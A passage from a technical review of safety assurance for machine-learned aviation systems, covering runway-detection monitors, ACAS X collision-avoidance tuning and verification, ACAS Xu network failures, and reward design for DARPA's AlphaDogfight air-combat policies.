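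Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the system performed well and that they understood the cases in which it failed. In a press release published by AVweb (2022), Daedalean said the system had identified runways both in and outside its training data. Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean's Visual Landing System* (2021) presents the company's video of eight of the landings, with the runways labelled "trained" or "untrained". The system's identification of untrained runways is some evidence that the network had learned more than the appearance of particular airports.

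The eighteen test approaches are weak evidence about safety. Not all of them were perfect, and even if they had been, the true failure rate could have been as high as 15% at the 95% confidence level. The tests also covered only one region in one month. They are mainly useful for exposing problems that a simulator may not reproduce. On the second flight, for example, the camera's fixed aperture and 5-millisecond exposure limit made the images darker than the scene looked to a person. In other images, trees hid the corners of the runway.

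Daedalean's system included a separate out-of-distribution detector, which scored how unfamiliar each input was. An engineer has to choose the score at which the system rejects an input, and a stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also discards more usable ones. Balduzzi and colleagues plotted this trade-off and showed examples of unfamiliar inputs that the detector had missed. The system also used a filter to combine estimates from successive images. A filter can average out random errors but not errors that persist from one image to the next, so the team measured how long the network's errors lasted.

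### Checking conditions during flight

The simplest runtime monitors check whether the aircraft and the image are within declared limits. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the German Aerospace Center tested such a monitor on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A network searches images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing pad, and the aircraft breaks off its landing if the network finds any. The test flights, at Cochstedt airport, used puppets instead of people.

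Torens and colleagues wrote one set of limits for the aircraft and a narrower set for the network, based on the available training data and engineering judgement.

| Quantity | Limits for the aircraft | Limits for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0–100 m | 20–50 m |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s |
| Camera angle | within 45° | within 10° |

The drone also had to stay over the airfield, where the background was fairly uniform. Trees, streets and cars would have made detection harder. Below the 20 m height limit, the aircraft is still landing but the network is outside its ODD, so a person who walks onto the pad during that time would need some other protection.

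The monitor also calculates each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of visual complexity) and number of edges. It uses fixed limits to remove very dark or badly blurred images. It then compares each property with its distribution in the training images, because an image can be sharp and well lit but still unlike anything the network learned from.

Torens and colleagues concluded that the monitor can support the performance and safety of the operation. The flights show that it can run on a real aircraft as part of a landing procedure. But they took place in daylight and good weather over a single airfield, so they provide little evidence about how the monitor would perform at dusk, in snow or over a city rooftop. Checks on properties of the whole image can also miss local problems, such as a shadow across the centreline or a person in grey on grey concrete, because these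 barely change the average brightness.

During a runway approach, the ODD monitor must also check the aircraft's position and orientation, which Dario and colleagues assume will come from satellite positioning and motion sensors. That works if the camera is meant to improve on satellite positioning. But if the camera is meant to replace satellite positioning when the signal fails, the monitor loses its input at the same moment.

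### Predicted uncertainty and geometric consistency

A network can also estimate how wrong its own output is likely to be. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to output a standard deviation, σ, for each corner coordinate along with the coordinate itself. If the actual error is e, training minimises a penalty of the form

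e² / (2σ²) + log σ

A large error is heavily penalised when σ is small, while the second term penalises a large σ. The penalty is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, so the network learns to predict larger uncertainties for images that resemble those on which it made larger errors. On the validation images the predictions were nearly right but slightly overconfident. The researchers suggest increasing every σ by about 20% for safety-critical use.

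Like other confidence estimates, these uncertainties can be far too small on unfamiliar images, so Valentin and colleagues added a check from satellite navigation, where a receiver with more satellites than it needs can test whether their signals agree. Four corners provide eight coordinates, and a pose has six unknowns, so two pieces of information are left over. The check works as follows:

1. The program finds the pose that best fits the four corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
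2. It calculates where the corners would appear from that pose.
3. It divides each remaining mismatch by its σ, squares the results and adds them up, with a correction for the fitting.
4. It rejects the image if the total exceeds a threshold.

If the predicted uncertainties are right, the false-alarm rate can be calculated. With two spare pieces of information, the chance that a good image's total exceeds t is e^(−t/2), where e here is the constant 2.718. A threshold of 9.2 therefore rejects about 1% of good images.

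In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No pose fits a runway of the known length with its far corners there, so the total was large and the check rejected the image. The researchers then introduced the same error into all the validation images, and the totals were clearly separate from those for the unaltered predictions.

That is a good result for this fault, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers chose the fault themselves and picked the validation images at random from the training collection. Dario and colleagues avoided a random split because pictures of the same runway are so similar that the validation set would not be independent. The 2025 network's average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels would therefore probably be larger at a new airport.

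Valentin and colleagues also acknowledge that the check weakens as the errors at different corners become correlated, and that it can fail completely if all the corners are off in the same way. If all four corners are five pixels too far left, the result looks almost exactly like a correct view from an aircraft whose nose points slightly further right, so the fit is nearly perfect.

A parallel runway could cause a more serious version of this problem. If the network finds the corners of a neighbouring runway with the same dimensions, those corners are geometrically consistent, so the predicted uncertainty may be low even though the pose is relative to the wrong runway. An independent position estimate would catch this mistake, but checking that the four corners agree would not. Airports with parallel runways supply about 64% of the LARD 2.0 images. For their 2026 network, Valentin and colleagues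 had to paint a small coloured block in the corner of each of these images to indicate the left, right or centre runway.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors test whether an input resembles the training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that monitors should instead detect when the model's output is wrong, because that is what matters for safety. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and propose judging monitors by how well they detect inputs outside that scope. This task is usually called out-of-model-scope detection.

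Detecting unfamiliar images and detecting a network's errors are different tasks. A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, and rejecting that image makes the system less available for no benefit. In one example, brightening the images cut a network's accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but more than 80% of its answers were still correct. It is not clear whether such images should count as out-of-distribution. A network may also be wrong about a familiar image, and an out-of-distribution detector that works as intended will accept the error.

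To measure the second problem, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by using the known origin of every image. They tested it with two kinds of network on 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images, none related to landing. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of objects, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

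The share of missed errors depends heavily on how often unfamiliar images occur. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. If half the images are unfamiliar, a detector that perfectly identifies unfamiliar images misses about 5% of the errors. If only one image in 100 is unfamiliar, it misses 83%, because most errors occur on familiar images. Normal operations should be closer to the second case, so the argument is probably stronger in practice than the experiment suggests.

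Changing the target also changes how engineers should build a monitor. Monitors often learn what "normal" looks like from all the training images, including those the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues removed these images from one monitor's training data, which takes almost no extra effort. The share of errors the monitor caught rose slightly, from 75% to 77%, and the share of alerts that were false did not increase.

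The main difficulty with the proposal is that developers can count a model's errors only where they have the correct answers. A monitor that predicts errors well on existing test data may predict them poorly in conditions the data don't cover, so rejecting unfamiliar inputs is a reasonable precaution, even if the network would have handled some of them correctly.

### How well the monitors work on landing images

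Dario and colleagues compared the approaches on runway detection. They trained a small detection network on 6,410 images of 22 runways from the first version of LARD, then tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images by a strict standard for the rectangle's position.

The researchers tested three monitors. The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checked the aircraft's position and orientation. The out-of-distribution monitor used the same four image properties as the German drone. The out-of-model-scope monitor recorded the range of values inside the network during correct detections and rejected an output when the values fell outside that range. The table converts the published results into shares of the network's wrong and correct outputs.

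| Monitor | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 77% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 80% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 80% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 52% | 39% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected one image in five at random would miss 80% of the errors and reject 20% of the correct outputs. The ODD and out-of-distribution monitors did little better. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught about as many errors as they did with fewer than half the false alarms, which supports the argument for predicting errors directly. All three together caught about half the errors, but they also rejected so many correct outputs that the outputs for the accepted images were only slightly more reliable than those for the original set.

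The results changed when the researchers degraded the images. In medium fog, the network was wrong on 26% of images, only moderately more than before. The out-of-distribution monitor caught three-quarters of these errors but also rejected 79% of the correct outputs. Under heavy random noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, which was close to the right response, while the out-of-model-scope monitor missed 94% of the errors. That monitor uses values from inside the network, and the noise evidently caused errors without pushing those values outside their normal range.

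Dario and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitors in sequence, checking conditions and images first and the network's internal values last. They also conclude that the false-alarm rates are still too high for safety-critical use. These were deliberately simple monitors on a small network, so better versions should be possible. Still, the experiment shows why a developer should report missed errors and false alarms together, since a monitor could avoid missing any errors by rejecting every input.

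In their 2026 study, Valentin and colleagues check the network's internal values more selectively, using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. Their network divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. They broke these descriptions into combinations of 512 recurring patterns, with only eight active at a time. They classed patterns that appeared about equally often in all four image sources as content, such as runway edges and threshold markings, and patterns concentrated in one or two sources as style, such as the colours of a particular satellite service.

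By the researchers' measure, about 82% of the network's reliance was on content. This is reassuring, but the measure did not predict accuracy. The network that had not first been trained on photographs scored 80%, although its average test error was much larger.

The monitor checks which patterns are active and rejects an image that contains too few of the useful ones. Using only 34 patterns, it correctly ranked a randomly chosen pair of good and bad images 96% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, the bad images were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame, so the test mostly measured whether the monitor could detect a missing runway. Predicting a three-pixel error on a visible runway is harder, and Dario and colleagues' monitors did badly at it. The method may also misclassify anything that all the sources share, such as clear skies, which would count as content.

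### When a table of errors can replace a monitor

For some systems, engineers can find every error before the aircraft flies. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) studies a design that pairs a network with a table of every input it gets wrong. To build the table, engineers run the network on every possible input and compare its answers with the known correct ones. In use, the program checks the table first and uses the network only if the input is not listed. Even a poor network becomes safe in this sense, although it needs a larger table.

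The guarantee covers every input on a finite grid. The program rounds any value between grid points to the nearest one, and the guarantee does not ensure that the answer for the rounded value is also right for the original. The method also requires a source of correct answers for the whole grid. Christensen and colleagues had a finite grid and a source of correct answers for a simplified collision avoidance system, in which each network has at most about four million possible inputs.

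This method cannot handle camera images. The corner-finding networks use colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the number of possible images of that size has more than 362,000 digits. In addition, no one has a table of the correct runway corners for each image. Safety nets suit networks that take a few measured quantities as input, such as the distance, direction and heading of another aircraft.

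## The ACAS X collision avoidance system

An airliner's collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft, mainly through radio replies from their transponders, and instructs the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when a collision looks possible within about 20 to 40 seconds. It is the last layer of protection, after air route design, air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which the US Congress made compulsory after two collisions in California, one over San Diego in 1978 that killed 144 people and one over Cerritos in 1986 that killed 82. In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a replacement, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X).

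TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. ACAS X looks up its advice in a table of numbers, which a computer calculates from a model of how aircraft move and a list of penalties. The calculation finds the advice with the lowest expected total penalty under that model. The standard table is not learned from data, but it can still have problems that closely resemble distribution shift and a flawed reward function, because real traffic can differ from the model and the penalties may not match what pilots, controllers and passengers want.

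### From written rules to a computed table

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how TCAS works. TCAS projects both aircraft's paths in straight lines and estimates when they will be closest and how far apart they will be at that point. If both the time and the distance are small, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilots respond after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the mildest instruction in that direction that gives enough. Many other rules deal with noisy sensors, multiple aircraft and changes of advice.

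These rules work well when people behave as the designers assumed. In 2002 two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany. One crew received a TCAS instruction to climb but descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. The other crew followed TCAS and also descended. Reversing the second crew's instruction would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it.

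The rules are also hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, though it contained only a few changes. More than 80% of recorded TCAS alerts in the United States occurred during normal operations. About half came from aircraft passing 500 feet apart vertically, which is legal when one of them is flying by visual rules.

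ACAS X treats collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions with uncertain results. The process has four parts: the possible situations, the available actions, the probability of each next situation, and the costs. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes these parts for the version that issues vertical instructions.

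- Five quantities describe a situation: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous instruction, and the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. That last number summarises all the horizontal motion, which keeps the table small enough to calculate.
- The actions are the instructions available to TCAS, plus issuing none.
- In the model, the other aircraft speeds up or slows down vertically at random, with small changes more likely than large ones. The pilots begin to follow an instruction after a random delay.
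- A near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a large cost. Issuing an alert, strengthening it and reversing it have smaller costs.

A method called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. In a simplified case, a collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01.

1. At closest approach, a collision costs 1 and every other outcome costs 0.
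2. One step earlier, the aircraft is slightly above the intruder. With no alert, there is a 10% chance of collision, for an expected cost of 0.10. A climb instruction cuts the chance to 1%, so its expected cost is 0.01 for the alert plus 0.01 for the remaining risk, or 0.02. The program stores both costs, and climbing is the better choice.
3. Two steps before closest approach, the aircraft is level with the intruder. If it waits, it has a 50% chance of reaching the situation in step 2 and a 50% chance of being safe, so waiting costs 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.010. An immediate climb instruction would leave a 0.2% risk of collision, for a total of 0.012. Waiting is cheaper.

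The optimised logic also often delays the alert when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, until it is clearer which will end up above the other. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. Their calculation covered up to 10 million situations, but it took only about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

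In flight, the sensors do not measure the situation exactly, so the tracking software supplies several possible situations with a probability for each. ACAS X averages each action's stored costs, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a situation in which climbing costs 0.02 and descending 0.05, and a 30% chance of one in which climbing costs 0.12 and descending 0.03. The average costs are then 0.050 for climbing and 0.044 for descending, so the system advises a descent even though climbing is better in the likelier situation. The system also adds costs that are not in the table, for example to prevent descents near the ground or to stop two aircraft from both climbing.

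### When the calculated advice is wrong

With a penalty of 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an alert, an alert is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of collision by more than one percentage point. Suppose the model estimates a reduction of 0.4 points in some situation. An alert would lower the expected collision penalty by 0.004 but add a penalty of 0.01, so the system does not issue one. If the true reduction is 1.2 points, the alert would have lowered the expected collision penalty by 0.012, and the system should have issued it under its own penalties. The model plays the role of training data here, and the system misses the alert because real operations differ from the model.

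Suppose instead that 0.4 points is correct, but regulators and passengers would want an alert for any reduction above 0.1 points. The system again gives no alert, this time because the alert cost is too high and should have been 0.001. The pilots would see no difference between these two failures, but better traffic data would fix only the first.

In early tests, the 2012 version of ACAS X issued over a third more alerts than TCAS (2,783 more) on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where aircraft fly near each other on purpose. Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute the increase to the system's model, which did not explicitly include such approaches. The remedy was a separate version, ACAS Xo, with a table optimised for these procedures. ACAS Xo applies that table to an aircraft the pilots select, while the general version, ACAS Xa, continues to protect against all other traffic.

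Assumptions about how quickly pilots respond also shape the table. In a simplified version where every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, the best action in the last five seconds is to do nothing, because no instruction could take effect in time. If the model allows for faster responses, alerts in those seconds become worthwhile. The actual table uses a range of delays, so it depends less on any one guess than TCAS does, but it still depends on that range being realistic.

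### Tuning the costs

There is no natural way to weigh a near-collision against an unnecessary alert, so the engineers adjusted the penalties by trial and error. Designers of automated driving face the same weighting problem. Holland and colleagues describe nine versions produced over 15 months. They estimated safety with millions of simulated encounters, generated from a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. To assess alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. They also examined hundreds of encounters by hand.

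The first version of ACAS X reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. It also issued 54% more instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude, which pilots dislike because they must climb or descend towards the threat. The first three versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of the disruptive alerts that force a climb or descent.

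| Problem in early versions | Change to the costs | Ninth version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Too many disruptive climbs and descents | A higher cost for alerts, and a new cost that grows with the change in vertical speed | 28% fewer |
| Too many reversals | A higher cost for the first reversal and an infinite cost for any later one | About two-thirds fewer |
| Too many altitude crossings | Costs adjusted to reserve crossings for suitable encounters, such as those with fast vertical closure | 53% fewer |

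All nine versions, including the one that reversed ten times, were substantially safer than TCAS on the main safety measure, so the engineers would have missed the problem if they had used that measure alone. The original design already had a penalty for reversals, but it was evidently too low to rule out behaviour that no pilot could follow. The infinite penalty is in effect a hand-written rule, although engineers can add it without rewriting the rest of the logic.

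The fixes had side effects. Because large changes in vertical speed now carry a larger penalty, ACAS X tends to start with a mild instruction and strengthen it if the aircraft keep converging. It therefore strengthened its alerts 6% more often than TCAS. TCAS more often starts with a strong instruction and then weakens it. It did this more than 9,200 times in the recorded encounters, compared with 14 times for ACAS X. Pilots probably prefer the new pattern, but it leaves them less time to respond when the mild instruction is not enough. The ban on a second reversal could also do harm if the other aircraft changed course again, though Holland and colleagues do not report such a case.

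### Comparison with TCAS

The usual safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Holland and colleagues calculated 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for the ninth version of ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. More than half of the remaining ACAS X risk came from near-collisions that the system itself caused, in encounters that would have been safe if it had done nothing. These induced near-collisions were half as common as with TCAS.

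The margin was smaller for a later version. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which developed much of ACAS X. The first three rows of the table give near-collisions per 100,000 simulated encounters, and the remaining rows count events in 293,101 recorded encounters.

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
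| Near-collisions, US traffic model | 21.8 | 17.4 | −20% |
| Near-collisions, second set | 43.6 | 36.3 | −17% |
| Near-collisions, third set | 4,106 | 1,873 | −54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 252,656 | 121,267 | −52% |
| Altitude crossings | 3,196 | 1,582 | −51% |
| Reversals | 1,029 | 556 | −46% |

The safety gain depends heavily on the set of encounters, so the fall from 59% to 20% may partly reflect different test conditions. The halving of alerts is more consistent, since Holland and colleagues had already reported reductions of 50% in one part of their paper and 59% in another.

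The recordings favour ACAS X in one respect. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the FAA's monitoring programme collected encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. Replaying them shows which alerts ACAS X would avoid, but not how often it would alert when TCAS had not. The engineers partly filled this gap by simulating procedures, which let them study parallel approaches in detail.

The tests also reflect US traffic. Half of the recorded US alerts come from aircraft passing 500 feet apart vertically under visual rules. Such encounters are rare in other countries, so the reduction in alerts could differ there. Holland and colleagues used a European traffic model as an additional safety check and planned to extend the tuning to other regions. If traffic changes later, someone has to notice that the model is out of date. Engineers can then update it and recalculate the table, which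 should be much easier than revising the TCAS rules.

### Searching for near-collisions

Near-collisions are so rare that random simulations are an inefficient way to study them. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for them instead. In adaptive stress testing, the learning program controls the surroundings of the system under test. Here it chose how the aircraft flew when their pilots were not following an instruction, and its score rewarded near-collisions that were as likely as possible:

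score = sum of log(probability of each disturbance) + outcome

The outcome term is a large bonus if the aircraft nearly collide, and otherwise minus the closest distance between them, which guides the search towards close encounters. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search favours a series of ordinary manoeuvres over one wild swerve. This matters because almost any system fails if another aircraft dives at it at the last moment.

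The testers had only a compiled version of ACAS X and could not see its internal state, so they controlled the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, which let the search return to a promising point and try a different continuation.

In a 2018 paper on ACAS X prototypes, Lee and colleagues searched 100 starting positions with two aircraft and found near-collisions from 18 of them. With three aircraft, they found near-collisions from 25 of 100. Random simulation of the two-aircraft cases found none in the same computing time. The starting positions were already dangerous and the search program was designed to find near-collisions, so these percentages are not failure rates.

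In one encounter, the system's instruction to climb was right when issued, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second response delay, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. The system reversed its instruction, but the second response delay left too little time to avoid a near-collision. Other near-collisions involved fast turns, sudden dives, or pilots who first moved against the instruction. Lee and colleagues judged many of these cases very unlikely in practice. The simulator also left out the earlier traffic warnings that would prepare real pilots.

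The three-aircraft tests exposed a problem in how the systems coordinate. Aircraft exchange messages in pairs to set which will climb and which will descend. In rare cases all three received conflicting messages, and the system gave them all the same vertical speed. They followed it and flew closer together without gaining any vertical separation. The developers knew of this problem, which also affects TCAS, and were working on it.

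Lee and colleagues then ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it waits longer before alerting. In one case, an aircraft was turning and climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and TCAS alerted early enough but ACAS X did not. Reducing unnecessary alerts partly conflicts with allowing more time for difficult encounters, and the costs determine the balance between them.

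### Checking the table against a proof

Testing covers only a sample of encounters, but a table has a finite number of entries, so researchers can check all of them. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) defines a "safe region" for each instruction. If the other aircraft is in that region and the pilot follows the instruction, a near-collision cannot happen under the model's assumptions. The model assumes that both aircraft fly straight as seen from above, the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed, and the pilot responds within a stated delay and with at least a stated acceleration. The researchers used a theorem-proving program to prove that the regions are safe under these assumptions, then compared the regions with ACAS X's advice at 648.6 billion grid points.

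Assuming a three-second response delay, 97.7% of the points were either safe or had no safer advice available. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, ACAS X gave advice outside the safe region when other advice would have been inside it. With an immediate response, that share was 2.4%.

In one example, an aircraft using ACAS X is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft is 1,200 feet above it, descending at the same rate, and they will reach the same horizontal position in about 22 seconds. If neither changes course, they pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds and are more than 1,000 feet apart vertically when they meet. ACAS X instead issues a "do not climb" advisory, and the pilot levels off after gaining about 155 feet. Meanwhile the other aircraft descends about 1,110 feet, to 89 feet above the first aircraft's starting altitude, which leaves 66 feet between them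 when they meet.

Jeannin and colleagues report that inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table were a major cause. This was an error in the model, since the costs would be unlikely to favour a near-collision. In response, the development team began improving the timing calculation.

The 2.3% is not the probability of bad advice in flight, because many grid points describe situations that aircraft rarely reach. The check also treats each instruction as final, even though ACAS X can correct itself a second later, and ignores the penalties that the system adds in flight. However, an entry that passes is safe only under the check's assumptions, which a turning aircraft violates. The check also covers only the grid points. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between them and can give advice that differs from the advice at every surrounding point.

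Jeannin and colleagues proposed three ways to use the safe regions in ACAS X itself. Engineers could add a heavy penalty to the optimisation for leaving a safe region, apply a similar penalty in flight, or check the final instruction and replace it if it is unsafe. The last option, a form of runtime assurance, gives the strongest guarantee but adds another component to the system.

Other researchers have since extended the mathematics. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) models encounters in which the other aircraft can manoeuvre. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) presents a way to derive the safe region automatically, and reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the ACAS X model to show how a safety proof for one formula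 describing the region can be transferred to an equivalent formula.

### Drones and compressed tables

Many drones cannot climb or descend as fast as airliners, so they need different instructions. ACAS Xu, for larger drones, and ACAS sXu, for small ones, use gentler vertical instructions and can also advise turns. Both systems must avoid gliders and other aircraft that may not have a transponder, so they rely on radar or cameras, whose errors are harder to model. The usual definition of a near-collision is based on the size of crewed aircraft, and researchers have proposed smaller distances for small drones.

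The traffic model is a larger problem. Researchers have built models for small drones from sources such as maps of the structures the drones might inspect. Katz and colleagues note that new kinds of aircraft may have too little flight data for an accurate model, so engineers must rely on expert judgement. In either case, the optimisation fills in the whole table, so no blank entries mark the situations where the model is mostly guesswork.

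A table for turns is larger than one for climbs because it needs more quantities, including the direction to the other aircraft, its heading and both aircraft's speeds. Researchers therefore proposed replacing an early ACAS Xu table with 45 small neural networks, which take about a thousandth of the space. Each network has six layers of 50 units and is trained to reproduce part of the table. The networks add a learned component to a system whose original logic was computed. The proposal also made ACAS Xu a standard test problem for programs that verify neural networks.

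Much of that research checks one output at a time, for example whether a network advises a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead. Passing such checks does not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision throughout an encounter. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed comparing the networks' advice with safe regions, as Jeannin and colleagues had done for the table. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tested the networks in a closed loop, working backwards from near-collisions to see whether an aircraft could reach them from outside the system's range.

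Bak and Tran tested the networks under favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, a drone that followed every instruction immediately, and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed. The search still found near-collisions, usually within a minute. In one, the drone was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft approaching from behind when the networks advised a turn back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a gentle left turn to a sharp right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, as the other aircraft's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

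Random testing could easily have missed some of these failures. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced about 17 near-collisions on average. When they were converging vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million produced none.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only in narrower cases, and only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid before passing them to the networks. One proof covers drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 590 to 710 knots), faster than airliners normally cruise. They found a near-collision at 964 feet per second when they used the original networks. Another proof fixes the drone's speed at 200 feet per second and the other aircraft's at 185. The proofs show that the method can work, but they don't cover most of the speeds at which drones fly.

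Bak and Tran searched the networks for failures but did not run the same search on the original table, so some of the failures may come from the table itself. The safety nets that Christensen and colleagues studied could make a network match its table at every grid point, but the network would then also reproduce the table's mistakes.

### Approval and deployment

The ACAS X failures described here were all found through simulation or mathematical analysis of prototypes, not through accidents. During development, the team also flew 279 planned encounters with ACAS Xa and used the results to check the simulators and find performance problems. A nine-month trial across the United States then showed that the traffic warnings and tracking software needed further changes.

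RTCA, a US organisation that writes standards for aviation equipment, accepted ACAS X as the next standard on 20 September 2018. The FAA has since issued a technical order that sets requirements for ACAS Xa and Xo equipment. Each type of aircraft also needs separate approval for the installation. Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the currently mandated system in 2025, and they expect the two systems to operate together for a long time. The standard and the order show that ACAS X is ready for approved use, but they don't show how many aircraft carry it in 2026.

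ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters and similar aircraft, was still a future step at the time of that review. In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, DC. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS worked as intended, and they cite the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters.

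## AI pilots trained for air combat

Engineers can check the table that ACAS X uses for its advice entry by entry, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such table. In 2019 DARPA started a contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to find out whether programs trained this way could fly a fighter. Programs from eight teams fought simulated dogfights, which are close-range gun fights between two aircraft. The contest was a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme that would move to real aircraft.

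*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the events. In the August 2020 final, a program from the small company Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. Heron's program then won all five rounds against an Air Force pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, who flew with a virtual-reality headset. Banger survived the first passes only in the last round, by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight.

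Luck is an unlikely explanation for the five wins. Five out of five is consistent with a true win rate as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level, but Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the course 5–0. The simulator's conditions matter more, because it gave each program the exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. Aviation Today (2020) reported that this never happens in actual combat. Banger saw similar information in the headset but had to read it while flying.

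The simulated gun fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within 1 degree of the direction of its nose:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

The gun's damage rate was zero at a distance of 3,000 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet. The gun did no damage at shorter distances. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or its altitude dropped below 1,000 feet. If neither aircraft had lost after five minutes, the fight was a draw.

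### How Lockheed built its reward

A program that moves the controls at random will almost never keep its aircraft's nose pointed within 1 degree of another fighter, so it would rarely receive any reward to learn from. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how Lockheed's team added shaping terms to the reward, based on advice from fighter pilots. The team trained three policies with different rewards, then trained a fourth to choose, ten times a second, which of the three should fly the aircraft.

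The "control zone" policy learned to get behind its opponent, where the opponent cannot easily shoot back. Two "shooter" policies learned to take shots. Their rewards combined these terms:

- **Position or aim.** The control zone policy earned points for being behind the opponent and pointing at it. The shooters lost points for pointing away from the opponent, wherever they were.
- **Damage.** All three policies earned points for having the opponent in their sights and lost points for being in the opponent's. For the control zone policy and one of the shooters, each was worth up to 3 points.
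- **Altitude.** The penalty was close to zero at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 feet and almost 4 points at 1,200 feet, so it took effect before the aircraft reached the 1,000-foot limit.
- **Closing speed and distance.** Only the control zone policy had these terms. They rewarded it for approaching from behind and penalised it for getting too close while doing so.

The published formulas give these values for the position and aim terms:

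| Situation | Control zone policy | Shooter policies |
|---|---|---|
| Directly behind the opponent, pointing at it | +1 | 0 |
| Directly behind the opponent, pointing 90° away | +0.5 | −0.73 |
| Head-on, pointing at the opponent | −1 | 0 |
| Opponent directly behind | −1 | −1 |

The reward term for the shooter policies is the same for a head-on attack as for an attack from behind. Pope and colleagues note that these policies therefore learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

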